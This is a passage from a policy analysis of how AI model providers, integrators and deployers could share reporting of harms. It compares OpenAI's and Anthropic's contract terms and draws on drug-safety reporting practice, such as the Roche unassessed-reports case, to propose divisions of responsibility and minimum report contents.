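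A customer that volunteers a report has no right to be told what went wrong. Anthropic may use feedback "without obligation to Customer", and OpenAI may use it without restriction or payment. Some developers release downloadable models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which disclaims warranties and contains no request for users to report harm.

The contracts give customers the job of catching mistakes. Anthropic makes the customer responsible for deciding whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. OpenAI's November 2026 terms make customers responsible for what AI agents do on their behalf and require them to provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences. OpenAI also states that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and it tells users of its healthcare product to verify information and rely on their own professional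 judgement.

A hospital could follow all these instructions, catch a dangerous omission and correct the letter without telling anyone outside the hospital. The integrator and the model provider would then miss an early warning of a fault that might injure a patient elsewhere.

A lawsuit can force some communication between the companies. OpenAI requires customers to cover its costs when a third party brings a claim related to an application they built on its models. A company that wants its costs covered must promptly notify the other company in writing. If the stroke patient sued OpenAI, OpenAI would have to tell the integrator about the case to claim its costs.

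The same clause does little to prompt a report if the patient sues the integrator. OpenAI's matching promise to protect the integrator covers only intellectual property claims, so the integrator could not invoke it and would have no contractual reason to tell OpenAI about the lawsuit. Customers must defend Anthropic only against claims about data they supplied or uses that Anthropic's rules prohibit. A lawsuit is also likely to arrive long after the provider could have prevented a second injury.

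The table compares the duties in the two companies' standard documents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and dates | Services agreement (May 2025 edition); data processing addendum (January 2026); security measures (November 2024); service terms (November 2026) | Commercial terms (June 2025); data processing addendum (February 2025) |
| Personal data breach at the provider | Provider tells customer without undue delay | Provider tells customer within 48 hours |
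| Unauthorised access to the customer's account | Customer tells provider promptly | Customer tells provider promptly |
| Security breach at the provider without personal data | No duty to tell customers | No duty to tell customers |
| Harm from the model's behaviour, seen by the customer | No duty to tell provider | No duty to tell provider; the usage policy requests a report |
| Dangerous model behaviour, found by the provider | No duty to tell customers | No duty to tell customers |

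In these two providers' contracts, notice of personal data breaches is standard and notice of harm is rare, as people usually assume. Notice of security breaches is less common than they assume.

### Monitoring and suspension by the provider

Providers can also look for problems themselves. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company designate some of its systems as "Covered Models". It may then keep customers' prompts and answers and review them for safety, even if it had previously agreed not to retain such data. This right extends to covered models sold through Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, where Anthropic otherwise has no technical access to what customers send or receive.

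This would help an investigator, because Anthropic might still have the exchange that produced the faulty letter if the hospital's tool ran on a covered model. But the terms say only that Anthropic "may" keep the data. They do not oblige it to do so, or to tell the integrator what a safety review finds.

Anthropic can also ask customers for information, and customers must cooperate with reasonable requests that support compliance with its usage policy. That wording clearly covers a request prompted by suspected fraud, but it is harder to apply to a request about the discharge letter, because nobody suspects the hospital of breaking the policy.

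OpenAI and Anthropic can both cut off a customer's access in an emergency. OpenAI may do so to stop a "security emergency", which includes use that could reasonably create a credible risk of harm to a third party. It promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer beforehand but may act first if necessary. Anthropic may suspend service over a risk to its systems or a breach of its rules, and it also promises reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing. In both cases the notice goes to the customer whose access is cut off, so another integrator whose product had the same weakness would not receive it.

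### Confidentiality and the loss of evidence

Both contracts treat a customer's prompts and the model's answers as the customer's confidential information. The integrator can therefore show its own logs to the hospital or a regulator without the model provider's permission, although privacy law may restrict this. The model provider generally cannot give those logs to another customer, but it could warn other customers about the fault in general terms if it did not reveal the integrator's information.

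Confidentiality terms are a more serious obstacle to sharing explanations. Suppose the model provider investigates the stroke and tells the integrator, in confidence, that a recent update made the model drop items from long lists. Anthropic's terms allow a customer to share Anthropic's confidential information with employees, agents and advisors who need to know it. OpenAI's list is similar but adds affiliates and contractors. A hospital that buys the integrator's product is normally none of these. Without further permission, the integrator could not tell the hospital about the finding, which the hospital needs in order to decide whether to keep using the tool.

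Both companies make an exception for disclosures required by law, so an integrator could include the finding in a mandatory report to a regulator. But Anthropic expects prompt notice and full cooperation with its efforts "to prevent or narrow the scope of disclosure", unless the law expressly forbids this. An integrator with 10 days to report a death could have to spend some of that time discussing the report's contents with Anthropic.

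A voluntary report has less protection, because the exception applies only where the law requires disclosure. OpenAI's terms also prohibit either party from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. An integrator might therefore need OpenAI's consent to publish an account of an accident that names OpenAI as its supplier. The clause seems to be about marketing, and OpenAI may never have used it to stop a safety warning, but a cautious lawyer would probably still advise asking first.

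A short exception in the contract could remove these obstacles by letting either company share safety information with regulators and affected customers. The companies could still withhold trade secrets and patients' names.

Deletion clauses also put evidence at risk. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends, unless the law requires it to keep the data or the customer has agreed otherwise in writing. It may also keep content that broke its rules, and if it has suspended or terminated the customer's access, it may share related information to protect others. The exception for rule-breaking content does not cover an ordinary malfunction such as the discharge letter. If the integrator cancelled its contract after the stroke, OpenAI could delete the best remaining record of what its model did.

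Anthropic also deletes data within 30 days of the end of the contract, but with wider exceptions that let it keep what it needs to resolve a dispute with the customer or combat harmful use. During the contract, Anthropic must promptly destroy a customer's confidential information on request, except for backups and anything it must keep by law. An integrator worried about a lawsuit could make such a request before anyone else knew there had been an accident. Agreeing in advance on who keeps safety records, as the MHRA advises drug companies to do, would reduce that risk.

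### Liability caps and warranties

Both providers limit most of their liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and generally exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. An integrator that spent $20,000 on the model in the year before the stroke could usually recover no more than $20,000 from the provider, even if it had to pay the patient $2 million. For trial versions of its services, Anthropic lowers the limit to $1,000, or to the past year's fees if those are less.

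The liability caps formally apply to both sides, but customers are more exposed. OpenAI exempts indemnities, which are promises to cover the other party's losses from certain claims, so a customer's indemnity for claims about its own application is unlimited. OpenAI's indemnity is also unlimited, but it covers intellectual property claims and would not help an integrator facing a claim from an injured patient.

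OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, while Anthropic supplies its services "as is". Neither promises accurate answers, and OpenAI expressly declines to guarantee that it will correct defects. OpenAI's warranty might not help the hospital's supplier, because if the documentation warned of omissions, an omission would be hard to call a breach.

### What OpenAI asks of its own suppliers

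When OpenAI is the buyer, its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require suppliers of goods, services or software to report any "actual or suspected" security incident to it within 48 hours. The duty covers all information a supplier holds for OpenAI, including non-personal data, and applies to disruptions of that information's availability or integrity.

OpenAI also requires more of its suppliers than it offers its own customers. Suppliers must promptly warn it of "any disruption, vulnerability, or emerging threat" that could compromise their software or services. They must give advance notice of material changes to their infrastructure or outside dependencies that could affect OpenAI's data. OpenAI can ask for their audit logs, and it can inspect their records and facilities during the contract and for a year afterwards. Customers can inspect OpenAI at most once a year, and only to check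 how it handles personal data.

OpenAI wrote these terms to protect its data and systems, so an integrator could not copy them unchanged into a safety agreement. For example, if a model omits a blood thinner from a letter, that is not a security incident under OpenAI's definition. The drafter would need to add a reporting trigger, such as an output that has seriously injured someone or could have done so.

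With that addition, the word "suspected" would require the model provider to warn the integrator after the stroke, before it had proved that the model was at fault. Advance notice of changes would help the integrator check whether the model had been updated that week. Access to logs would let it compare its own record of the exchange with the provider's. OpenAI evidently considers duties of this kind reasonable for its own suppliers, which weakens any argument that they are too burdensome for a technology supplier. A model provider could reply that it has far more customers than a typical supplier, and that giving each of them logs and broader inspection rights would cost much more than sending them a warning.

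Providers can introduce such terms more easily than integrators can. Anthropic can change its standard contract 30 days after posting the new text, or immediately if the reason is a change in the law. OpenAI gives at least 30 days' notice of most changes that materially affect customers, although orders that both parties have already signed generally keep the old terms. Either company could therefore require thousands of customers to report serious injuries without negotiating with each one. An integrator that wants warnings in return has to negotiate for them, and small integrators have little leverage. The AI Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms for the agreements that Article 25(4) requires, which smaller integrators could cite in negotiations.

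## Dividing responsibility along the supply chain

OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms do not require anyone to report an injury, so they also do not assign the work of investigating it, warning other users or telling a regulator. Drug companies divide that work in detail. They start from the rule that a company may pay somebody else to do its safety reporting but remains answerable to the regulator for the result, regardless of the contract.

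### Delegating the work but not the responsibility

Under Module I of NAMMD's *Guideline on Good Pharmacovigilance Practices* (2013), the Romanian medicines agency's adopted version of the EU's official guidance on monitoring medicines, a marketing authorisation holder can subcontract safety tasks to another organisation. The holder can even subcontract the role of the qualified person, who oversees its safety monitoring in the EU and answers regulators at any hour. But ultimate responsibility for every task "always remains with the marketing authorisation holder". The European Medicines Agency's ICH E2D guideline applies the same rule to agreements of every kind and adds that partners should pass cases on as fast as they can, since the holder's deadline stays the same.

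The holder therefore cannot use the contract as a defence, but can use it to get the information and help it needs to comply. Module I asks for detailed descriptions of the delegated tasks, agreed definitions and timelines, and a way to check that both sides are keeping to them. The qualified person should know what the contract says about safety and have the authority to request changes. Some of this has been law since February 2026, when *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466* (2025) began requiring these subcontracts to describe each party's role and, where relevant, how the parties will exchange safety data.

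The AI Act similarly attaches duties to roles, and a contract cannot change a company's role. Even if an integrator promised to handle all incident reports, a model provider covered by Article 55 would still have to submit its own.

Many integrators, however, have less bargaining power than a drug licence holder. The drug rule makes a company responsible for work that others do, on the assumption that it can control that work through the contract. This is reasonable if the company can refuse bad terms. A small software firm buying access to a leading model usually has to accept the terms on offer, so sole responsibility would expose it to penalties without giving it any way to make the model provider cooperate.

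Some writers on AI want responsibility to follow control instead. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would divide it according to each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a register of who holds each layer of an AI system. Under that proposal, being recorded as the owner would not in itself make a downstream company responsible for layers it cannot control. Dividing responsibility by control seems fairer to small integrators but harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to establish who controlled what before deciding whom to penalise. Drug regulators avoid this problem by naming one responsible company in advance.

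### Choosing who holds the safety database

Partners that share a drug also often choose one company to hold the global safety database, the master record of every case involving the product. Somebody using that database may notice a pattern in three reports of liver failure from three different countries, which may look like coincidence if each report is in a separate database.

A licence between two American drug companies, AMAG and Palatin, filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, shows how companies can divide safety duties. The clause appears in Law Insider's *Common use of Adverse Event Reporting Clause in Contracts*. AMAG alone maintains the global safety database. AMAG also monitors safety and reports to regulators in the territory its licence covers, while Palatin or its other licensees do so elsewhere. The clause divides these duties "as between the Parties", so it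 settles what the companies owe each other and leaves regulators free to pursue whoever holds the licence. AMAG had bought rights to a drug that Palatin developed, so the database holder does not have to be the inventor.

Other partners keep separate databases. Under a clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Pharmacovigilance Clause in Contracts*, each company maintains a database for its own territory and they exchange safety data. Neither company then depends on the other for its records, but the databases can become inconsistent unless the companies compare them regularly.

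The AI Act already distinguishes between a model and the products built on it, and responsibility for safety reporting could be divided the same way. The integrator would keep the record of cases involving its product, and the model provider would keep the record of cases involving its model across all the products that use it. This would suit AI better than a division by territory, because a hosted model can serve customers in many countries at once.

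### The five-day route in the United States

US drug rules let some companies pass a report on instead of filing it themselves. Under the federal regulation *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* (eCFR), the company that holds a drug's approval must tell the Food and Drug Administration within 15 days about any reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Any other company named on the label as manufacturer, packer or distributor has the same duty, but to avoid duplicates it may instead send its reports to the approval holder within five calendar days of receiving them. The approval holder must then handle them as the regulation requires.

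A distributor that takes this route has to forward every serious report, including reports of reactions that the label already lists. The approval holder decides which reactions are unexpected, so the distributor doesn't need medical staff to do this. The distributor must keep a copy of each report, the dates it received and forwarded the report, and the approval holder's name and address. An inspector can use these records to see which company caused a delay.

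The regulation itself, not a contract, replaces the distributor's duty to file with a duty to forward, and it requires another company to take over the filing.

A small integrator could use the same arrangement. The firm that sells the hospital its letter-drafting tool may have nobody who can tell whether the model or its own software dropped the blood thinner, but it could still forward every report of serious injury to the model provider within five days. If the integrator has a duty to file under Article 73 of the AI Act, it would also have to file the report itself, because the Act does not let integrators forward a case instead and a contract cannot change that. Where neither company has a legal duty to file, forwarding would inform the model provider, but the case might never reach a regulator.

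### A responsibility matrix for AI

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that plans for AI security incidents specify how model developers, platform providers and deployers hand work to one another and escalate problems. A safety agreement could specify the same steps for injuries. The matrix below adapts the drug companies' division of labour to AI, combining duties from the AI Act with tasks that only a contract could currently assign.

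| Task | Model provider | Integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Accepts reports from integrators and the public; looks for similar cases among other customers | Leads: gives all its deployers one contact point and logs every report | Collects reports from staff and affected people and passes them on |
| Triage | Judges whether the model may be at fault and who else is exposed | Leads: judges how serious the case is and which companies need it | Explains what happened to the person |
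| Technical investigation | Leads on the model: tries to reproduce the failure and compares versions | Leads on the product: checks its code, settings and instructions to the model | Preserves records and explains how staff used the tool |
| Regulatory filing | Files on the model where the law requires | Files on the product where the law requires | Files any report its own sector requires; takes over the Article 73 report if it cannot reach the integrator |
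| User warning | Warns every integrator that uses the affected model | Warns all its deployers | Warns staff and affected people |
| Fix | Corrects the model or restores an earlier version | Adds a safeguard, disables a feature or changes model | Adds a human check or stops using the tool |

The columns describe roles, and one company may fill several. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies who held each role, and its coding rules are a useful guide. Under these rules, for example, a platform whose own AI answers people in public counts as the deployer. If the platform also built the model, it fills all three columns and needs internal procedures for these tasks instead of a contract.

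The deployer's part in intake matters because automated monitoring misses many failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 percent of incidents. The study covered problems in running the services, so the figure may not apply to injuries. The share could well be higher for failures such as a fluent, well-formatted letter that omits a drug, since the letter would contain no obvious error for a monitor to detect.

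The integrator and the model provider both lead the technical investigation, so each may blame the other and stop investigating. A contract could keep the integrator in charge of the case until the model provider accepts in writing that the fault lies in the model. Until then, the integrator would at least have to keep questioning the provider.

Fixes can also cause harm. If the model provider switched off a model that was writing faulty discharge letters, the shutdown might also disable a fire brigade's dispatch software that relies on the same model. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that companies define who has the authority to take disruptive steps such as disabling an application. An AI agreement should define this authority for each layer of the supply chain and specify how much warning the other companies get.

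### Provider-led, integrator-led and parallel filing

The matrix puts the integrator in charge of most cases, but companies could organise the work differently.

In a provider-led design, the model provider would receive reports from all its integrators, keep the main database and file with regulators. It could more easily notice that hospitals using five different products had all seen the same omission. But it would also be judging complaints about its own model, often without knowing the patient's circumstances or how the product works. Its customers might hesitate to describe their failures to a supplier that competes with them. The design is also harder to apply when a product uses models from several developers, which *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* predicts will become more common. If one model summarises the patient's notes and another checks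 the letter, neither provider is the obvious one to lead the reporting.

An integrator-led design matches how people report problems. The same work cites a European Commission poll on faulty consumer products, in which 81 percent of people who had a problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26 percent to the manufacturer and 10 percent to a government agency. Model providers are even less visible to users than manufacturers of consumer products. The integrator also understands its own product and would already have to file the Article 73 report if the product were high-risk.

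No single integrator sees the whole pattern. If a hundred integrators each record one strange omission, each may treat it as a fluke. Investigations also stall if the model provider doesn't respond. *Regulating AI Agents* cites evidence that software suppliers have sometimes shifted risk management onto end users, and warns that this undermines safety when users have no practical control. An agreement that left integrators to investigate models they cannot inspect would create the same problem.

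Parallel filing would require each company to report what it knows. A precedent is the US rule for prescription drugs sold without an approved application, which have no approval holder. Under the eCFR, any company named on the label of such a drug as manufacturer, packer or distributor must report serious and unexpected reactions within 15 days. This approach suits AI in one respect, since most AI products have no licence holder either. If one company failed to report a case, another still could.

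When several companies report the same harm, they can create duplicate reports, which the European Medicines Agency warns make it harder to detect new safety problems. A model fault could produce one report from the model provider about the model and 40 from integrators about injured people. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether harm spread across many deployments of one model counts as one incident or many. Drug reports carry case numbers that help regulators match them. AI companies would also need a shared case number, or regulators could count the same injury more than once.

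The integrator-led design seems best for individual cases, as long as the model provider keeps its own database across customers and is obliged to answer questions. Parallel filing makes more sense for deaths and other severe harm, where a missed report is worse than a duplicate.

### Too many customers for individual agreements

A model provider with thousands of customers cannot negotiate any of these designs with each one, and integrators often buy from several providers. Ten providers that each supplied the same thousand integrators would need 10,000 separate agreements.

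Drug companies avoid part of this problem because EU practice, as Medicines for Europe describes it, requires agreements only with some partners and subcontractors, not with hospitals that prescribe the drug. A model provider could likewise exempt a company that uses its chatbot to write advertisements, but it would still need agreements with every integrator whose product could injure somebody.

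#### Standard terms, with negotiated agreements for high-risk uses

The model provider could add a short safety clause to its standard terms and negotiate a fuller agreement with integrators in medicine, policing and similar fields. This would be the fastest option to introduce.

Deciding which uses are high-risk is difficult. A model provider may not know what its customers are building, so integrators would have to declare their uses. Even then, a deployer might later use the product for something else. The AI Act's list would also be a poor cut-off, since it probably leaves out the hospital's letter tool. A better test would be whether a wrong answer could foreseeably cause serious injury.

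Providers would also write the standard clause, and they might ask customers for prompt reports while promising little in return. The voluntary model terms that the AI Office may recommend could help if they included a duty for providers to warn customers.

#### Duties that pass through cloud resellers

When an integrator buys a model from a cloud reseller, the reseller may be the only company that has contracts with both the integrator and the model provider. The model provider could require the reseller to put safety terms in its customers' contracts, and the reseller could require integrators to do the same with deployers.

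The drug industry has rules for chains like this. The European Commission's 2025 regulation lets subcontractors delegate tasks further only with the licence holder's written consent, and it applies the required contract terms to them when they do. Companies can also show new partners what they have already promised. PhaseBio's *License Agreement* (2021) with the drug company Alfasigma includes a schedule of deadlines for reporting serious events, with copies of two other pharmacovigilance agreements attached. These are with MedImmune, which had licensed the drug to PhaseBio, and SFJ, PhaseBio's development partner.

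A model provider could not approve every integrator in writing, but a reseller could attach the same terms to every sale. However, each extra company that handles a report adds delay and another chance to lose it. A reseller that has chosen not to see its customers' prompts and answers would also have little to add. It would be safer to have integrators report directly to the model provider and have the reseller only forward warnings, since it knows which customers use the affected model.

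#### A shared reporting hub

With a hub, each company would need one connection instead of many, for a total of 1,010 in the example of ten model providers and a thousand integrators. Drug companies already use a hub alongside their private agreements. EU regulators collect reports of suspected drug reactions in a database called EudraVigilance, and licence holders must monitor the data they can access there. A company can therefore learn about cases that its partners never sent.

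*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes several ways to organise a reporting hub. One example is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes a single report of an oil spill or a railway accident and routes it to the responsible agencies. In a federated system, separate organisations would keep their own databases but use a common standard. Gailmard and colleagues prefer to extend existing reporting systems. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would receive reports about AI in medical devices and flag cases that concern another agency. Companies would not have to report twice, but somebody would still have to notice when the same model had failed in a hospital and an aircraft.

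Voluntary hubs have a mixed record. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than two million reports since 1975. Aviation workers trust it because NASA, which runs it, does not regulate airlines and removes names from reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator cannot use the reports to punish people. The US railway regulator copied the model and put NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. AI looks closer to rail in how hard it would be to recruit companies. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. AI harms also cross many industries, so a hub would have to persuade far more companies to join than the aviation system did.

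Hubs can be good at sending warnings. Gailmard and colleagues describe a US government pilot that notified more than 7,600 organisations about security flaws, which led them to address more than three million flaws. They also note that the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended a centre for sharing information about AI security threats. Neither was designed for injuries caused by a model's answers, which are harder to find than a known software flaw. Still, a hub could help the model provider reach integrators it has never dealt with.

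A hub would not remove the need for contracts. It could receive the stroke report and alert other hospitals, but without legal powers it could not make the model provider save its logs or the integrator disclose its settings.

#### Statute alone

Legislators could put all the reporting duties in law instead of leaving them to contracts. A law carries penalties and binds companies that would not agree to a contractual duty. But few countries have tried this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that, in the jurisdictions it covers outside the EU, no AI provider has a binding duty in force to report serious incidents. The study does not cover the United States, where three states have passed reporting laws, but those laws do not cover ordinary product failures.

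Some governments route AI incident reports through existing channels. South Korea's 2026 guidelines for AI in finance require financial companies to report an AI incident to their regulator immediately if it could grow into a risk to the financial system, using the same system as for other financial incidents. The regulator gets the deployer's account quickly, but the model provider might never hear of the incident.

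Laws are also too general to settle every practical question. A statute can require the model provider to help with an investigation, but the companies still have to agree on who the contacts are, which log entries they need and how to identify the model version. Private agreements are still necessary under drug law, even though it is far older and more detailed than AI law.

Short standard terms backed by a statutory minimum would probably be the most workable arrangement. The law would require integrators to report serious harm to the model provider, and model providers to warn integrators. Negotiated agreements would add detail where the danger was greatest, and a hub would pass warnings to companies outside the supply chain. Standard terms could come first because they need no legislation, but they would remain weak until failing to comply had consequences.

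### Open-weight models

Providers of downloadable models, often called open-weight models, do not have the continuing relationship with users that these arrangements depend on. A provider may not know who has its model, and it cannot see how they use it or withdraw a faulty version from their computers. The integrator therefore takes on most of the duties in the model provider's column of the matrix, including fixing faults.

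Unlike users of a hosted model, the integrator can keep the exact version that failed and run it again. It should therefore record which model file it used and any changes it made.

The developer can still publish an address for reports, post public warnings and release a corrected version. The website that distributes the model could alert people who have downloaded it. The developer could also make reporting a condition of the licence, although it would struggle to find users who ignored the condition.

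Under European law, Article 25(4) will require a written agreement even for openly released general-purpose models, but a developer cannot negotiate with an unknown downloader. The developer might be able to meet the requirement by publishing terms that the integrator accepts on download. Those terms would have to specify the information and help that the integrator needs, so a bare disclaimer would not be enough.

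Many companies use open-weight models through a hosting service instead of running them themselves. The host has some of the evidence and control that the developer lacks, because it can keep logs, freeze a version and warn its customers. The integrator could therefore sign a safety agreement with the host, though perhaps only the developer could explain how training caused a fault.

If a model has no active developer, the reporting duty could fall on the company whose name is on the product, which would be the integrator. American drug rules assign the duty this way for unapproved drugs.

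### Injured people who have no contract

The stroke patient has no contract with the integrator or the model provider, and normally could not enforce a contract between them. A safety agreement could still require the hospital to tell patients when software helped write a letter and where to report a problem, and require every company in the chain to accept reports from anyone. Drug companies already accept reports from people they have never dealt with, and the European Medicines Agency's guideline requires them to treat a case they learn about through a lawsuit as a safety report. AI companies could adopt that rule, so that the engineers who can fix the fault would also learn of the legal claim.

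Some victims cannot tell which company to contact. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it in July 2026 but did not know whose agent it was. A hub with a single public contact point would help in such cases if it could ask model providers to check their records.

Compensation depends on liability law. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence, to manufacturers of defective software and components. The stroke patient might therefore have a claim against the model provider as well as the integrator, whatever the contract between them said about who pays. The directive also lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. It covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

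The patient would still have to show that the product was defective and caused the stroke. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* argues that AI supply chains make failures hard to isolate, and that power differences between the parties affect which remedies people get and how likely they are to get them. A patient who cannot find out which model wrote the letter may end up suing only the hospital.

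## Collecting reports and deciding which are serious

When an integrator handles intake for all its deployers, most reports will be about slow responses or clumsy wording, and a few will describe somebody who got hurt. Drug companies find the cases that matter by asking whether each report contains enough information to count as a case, whether the reaction was serious, whether the medicine might have caused it, and whether the label already warns about it.

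### How drug companies sort a report

EU rules, as summarised by the trade publication Pharma Now, treat a report as valid only if it meets four minimum criteria: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspect medicine and a suspected reaction. The reporter can be the patient, and an age, a sex or a set of initials is enough to make the patient identifiable. A rumour that "some patients" fainted is not a valid report until the company establishes that at least one particular patient exists. Companies keep incomplete reports and try to get the missing information.

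Under a fixed definition, a reaction is serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts them in hospital or keeps them there longer, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Other medically important events also count. Seriousness depends on a reaction's consequences, not its intensity, so a severe headache that passes is not serious, but a mild stroke that requires a night in hospital is. Serious cases go to regulators on a short deadline, while others go later or only in periodic summaries.

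A reaction can be reported on the suspicion that the medicine caused it, without proof. When a doctor or patient reports a reaction without being asked, regulators assume that the reporter suspects the medicine. If a patient's doctor disagrees with the patient's report, EU guidance does not let the company discard the report for that reason, and the company records both opinions.

The rule differs for "solicited" reports, which a company gathers through an organised programme such as a survey or a patient support service. People in these programmes mention all sorts of events, so an assessor must judge whether the medicine is a plausible cause. The assessor considers the timing, the patient's other illnesses and medicines, and whether the symptoms stopped when the patient stopped taking the medicine.

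The company decides whether a reaction is expected by comparing it with the label. Even a listed reaction is unexpected if its nature, severity or outcome goes beyond what the label describes. For example, a death from a listed reaction is unexpected unless the label warns that the reaction can be fatal. In the United States, the short deadline applies to reactions that are both serious and unexpected. In the EU, it applies to all serious reactions, and whether a reaction is expected mainly affects which cases companies follow up first.

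These rules favour reporting too much over reporting too little. A single report rarely proves anything, but several similar ones might. If every company waited for proof before reporting, nobody could connect the cases.

### The reports that Roche never assessed

Reports can be triaged only if they reach the people who do the triage. In early 2012, MHRA inspectors made a routine visit to the British headquarters of the Swiss drug company Roche. That June, the European Medicines Agency (2012) announced that Roche had identified some 80,000 reports, including 15,161 reports of deaths, that nobody had evaluated to determine whether they should be sent to EU authorities as suspected adverse reactions. Roche soon gave a smaller total, which regulators had yet to verify. The inspection also found problems with the handling of about 23,000 other suspected reactions and about 600 from clinical trials.

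The 80,000 reports came from an American patient support programme. *Roche v SOS for Health* (2014), a High Court judgment in a dispute about a later inspection, reports that the MHRA was particularly concerned about the Access Solutions programme. Roche's affiliate Genentech ran it to help patients and doctors with insurance and funding, and used contractors such as McKesson for some of the work. The MHRA found that Genentech and McKesson had received adverse event reports and failed to pass them on. A Roche spokesman quoted by Medical Xpress (2012) confirmed that possible side effects picked up by the programme never reached Roche's database for evaluation, and said this was "not intentional". Fox News reported that the programme's reports dated back to 1997.

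The number of deaths was less alarming than it sounded because, as the European Medicines Agency explained, the programme recorded every participant's death regardless of cause, partly to manage insurance payments and shipments of medicine. Many patients may have died of the disease they were being treated for. But a death caused by a drug could have looked the same in those records, and nobody had checked whether drugs had caused any of the deaths.

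In 2013, Genentech found about 1.2 million more records related to the programme. The European Medicines Agency reviewed Roche's additional data for 19 medicines with EU-wide licences and others with national ones. It found no important new safety concerns and did not change its advice on any of the medicines. The European Commission could have fined Roche up to 5 percent of its annual EU turnover, but closed the case without a penalty, as its notice *Pharma investigations* (2017) records. Roche accepted all the inspection findings, and the Commission was satisfied with its corrections.

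Those reports revealed nothing important, but nobody could have known that before assessing them. Roche had a safety database and staff to run it, but it failed because it did not treat conversations about insurance as a source of safety reports.

AI companies have many similar channels, including support tickets, refund requests, account managers, thumbs-down ratings, developer forums and security bug reports. Suppose a hospital pharmacist tells the integrator's helpdesk that the letter tool has again left a blood thinner out of a letter. The helpdesk suggests regenerating the letter, which works, and closes the ticket. Everyone has acted reasonably, but the people responsible for safety never hear about a fault that could cause a stroke.

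A safety agreement should list every channel through which each company hears from users and name someone to screen each one. The screening duty should extend to contractors, because many companies outsource customer support. Staff only need to recognise that a message might describe harm and forward it, without judging the cause.

### Who notices when AI causes harm

Reports from outsiders are important because companies' own monitoring detects few of the incidents that become public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on news reports. Internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them, or 5 percent. The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. As Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, the database would tend to miss problems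 that a company found and fixed privately, so the true share of incidents detected internally is probably higher.

The study also tested whether real incidents triggered the duties in three sets of rules, including the AI Act. It started with 1,365 records, removed deliberate misuse and other less relevant cases, and used automated text analysis to look for signs of compliance in the rest. It found no evidence of a report in 82.9 percent of the incidents it classified as subject to Article 73.

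That figure is weak evidence that companies broke the law. The study came out in May 2026, before Article 73 formally applied. Companies also report to authorities, not the public, so a news article might not mention a report that exists. Mumtaz and colleagues distinguish missing public evidence from a legal finding of non-compliance.

In the same study, 87.5 percent of the incidents that companies detected themselves showed full or partial compliance with the AI Act's monitoring duty, compared with 5.3 percent of the others. Part of that gap comes from the study's method, which used the way an incident came to light as one of the signs of monitoring. The study supports giving outsiders an easy way to report, but it cannot show how much better companies would do if they monitored more.

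### The minimum contents of an AI report

AI companies could adapt the four elements of a valid drug report. The table below proposes an equivalent for each.

| Element | Drug report | AI report |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Somebody the company can identify, including a patient | A person or organisation the company can contact, or an automated monitor whose alert a person has reviewed |
| Who was affected | An identifiable patient | A person, group, organisation or computer system that the event harmed or put at risk |
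| Suspect product | The medicine | The product's name and roughly when somebody used it |
| Suspected event | An adverse reaction | An output, action or omission that may have contributed to harm, or could have done |

The hospital's report about the stroke would pass easily because it names the hospital, the patient, the letter tool and the missing blood thinner. The hospital doesn't have to know which model the tool uses or show that the omission caused the stroke.

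The model's name and version should not be part of the minimum, because the people who see harm often cannot supply them. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* has listed the developer as unknown in almost half of the publicly reported cases it analyses. The integrator knows which model its product was using and can add these details before forwarding the report.

*Whose Risks Count?* offers some evidence on how visible model suppliers are, based on 9,001 incidents from three public databases. The study used a large language model to identify, from the records and news articles for each incident, the deployer, the provider of the system and any "upstream provider", meaning the supplier of the component that failed or through which the harm occurred. On a test set of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

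The main analysis covers the 1,901 incidents in which a deployer or provider had filed suitable reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Counting upstream providers as well added only 53 incidents. Those 53 are limited to incidents where the upstream provider had suitable filings and the study had not already matched the incident to another company. They exclude incidents whose upstream supplier was a private company such as OpenAI, which the wider dataset links to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. The figure therefore doesn't show how often model suppliers are involved in incidents or how often the public can identify the model behind a product.

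### Cases that do not fit the form

The minimum report works for the stroke case because one patient suffered one injury after one letter. Several kinds of AI incident are harder to fit into that format.

#### Harm spread across many users

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined how well a set of rules for flagging incidents would handle products that do a little harm to a great many people. They designed a flowchart with eight criteria, including whether AI played a causal role, how severe the harm was, and whether the incident shared a root cause with earlier ones. They then applied it to ten real and constructed incidents. It classified five as needing international coordination ("escalate"), two as meriting a warning or support ("alert"), and three as needing no international response ("discard").

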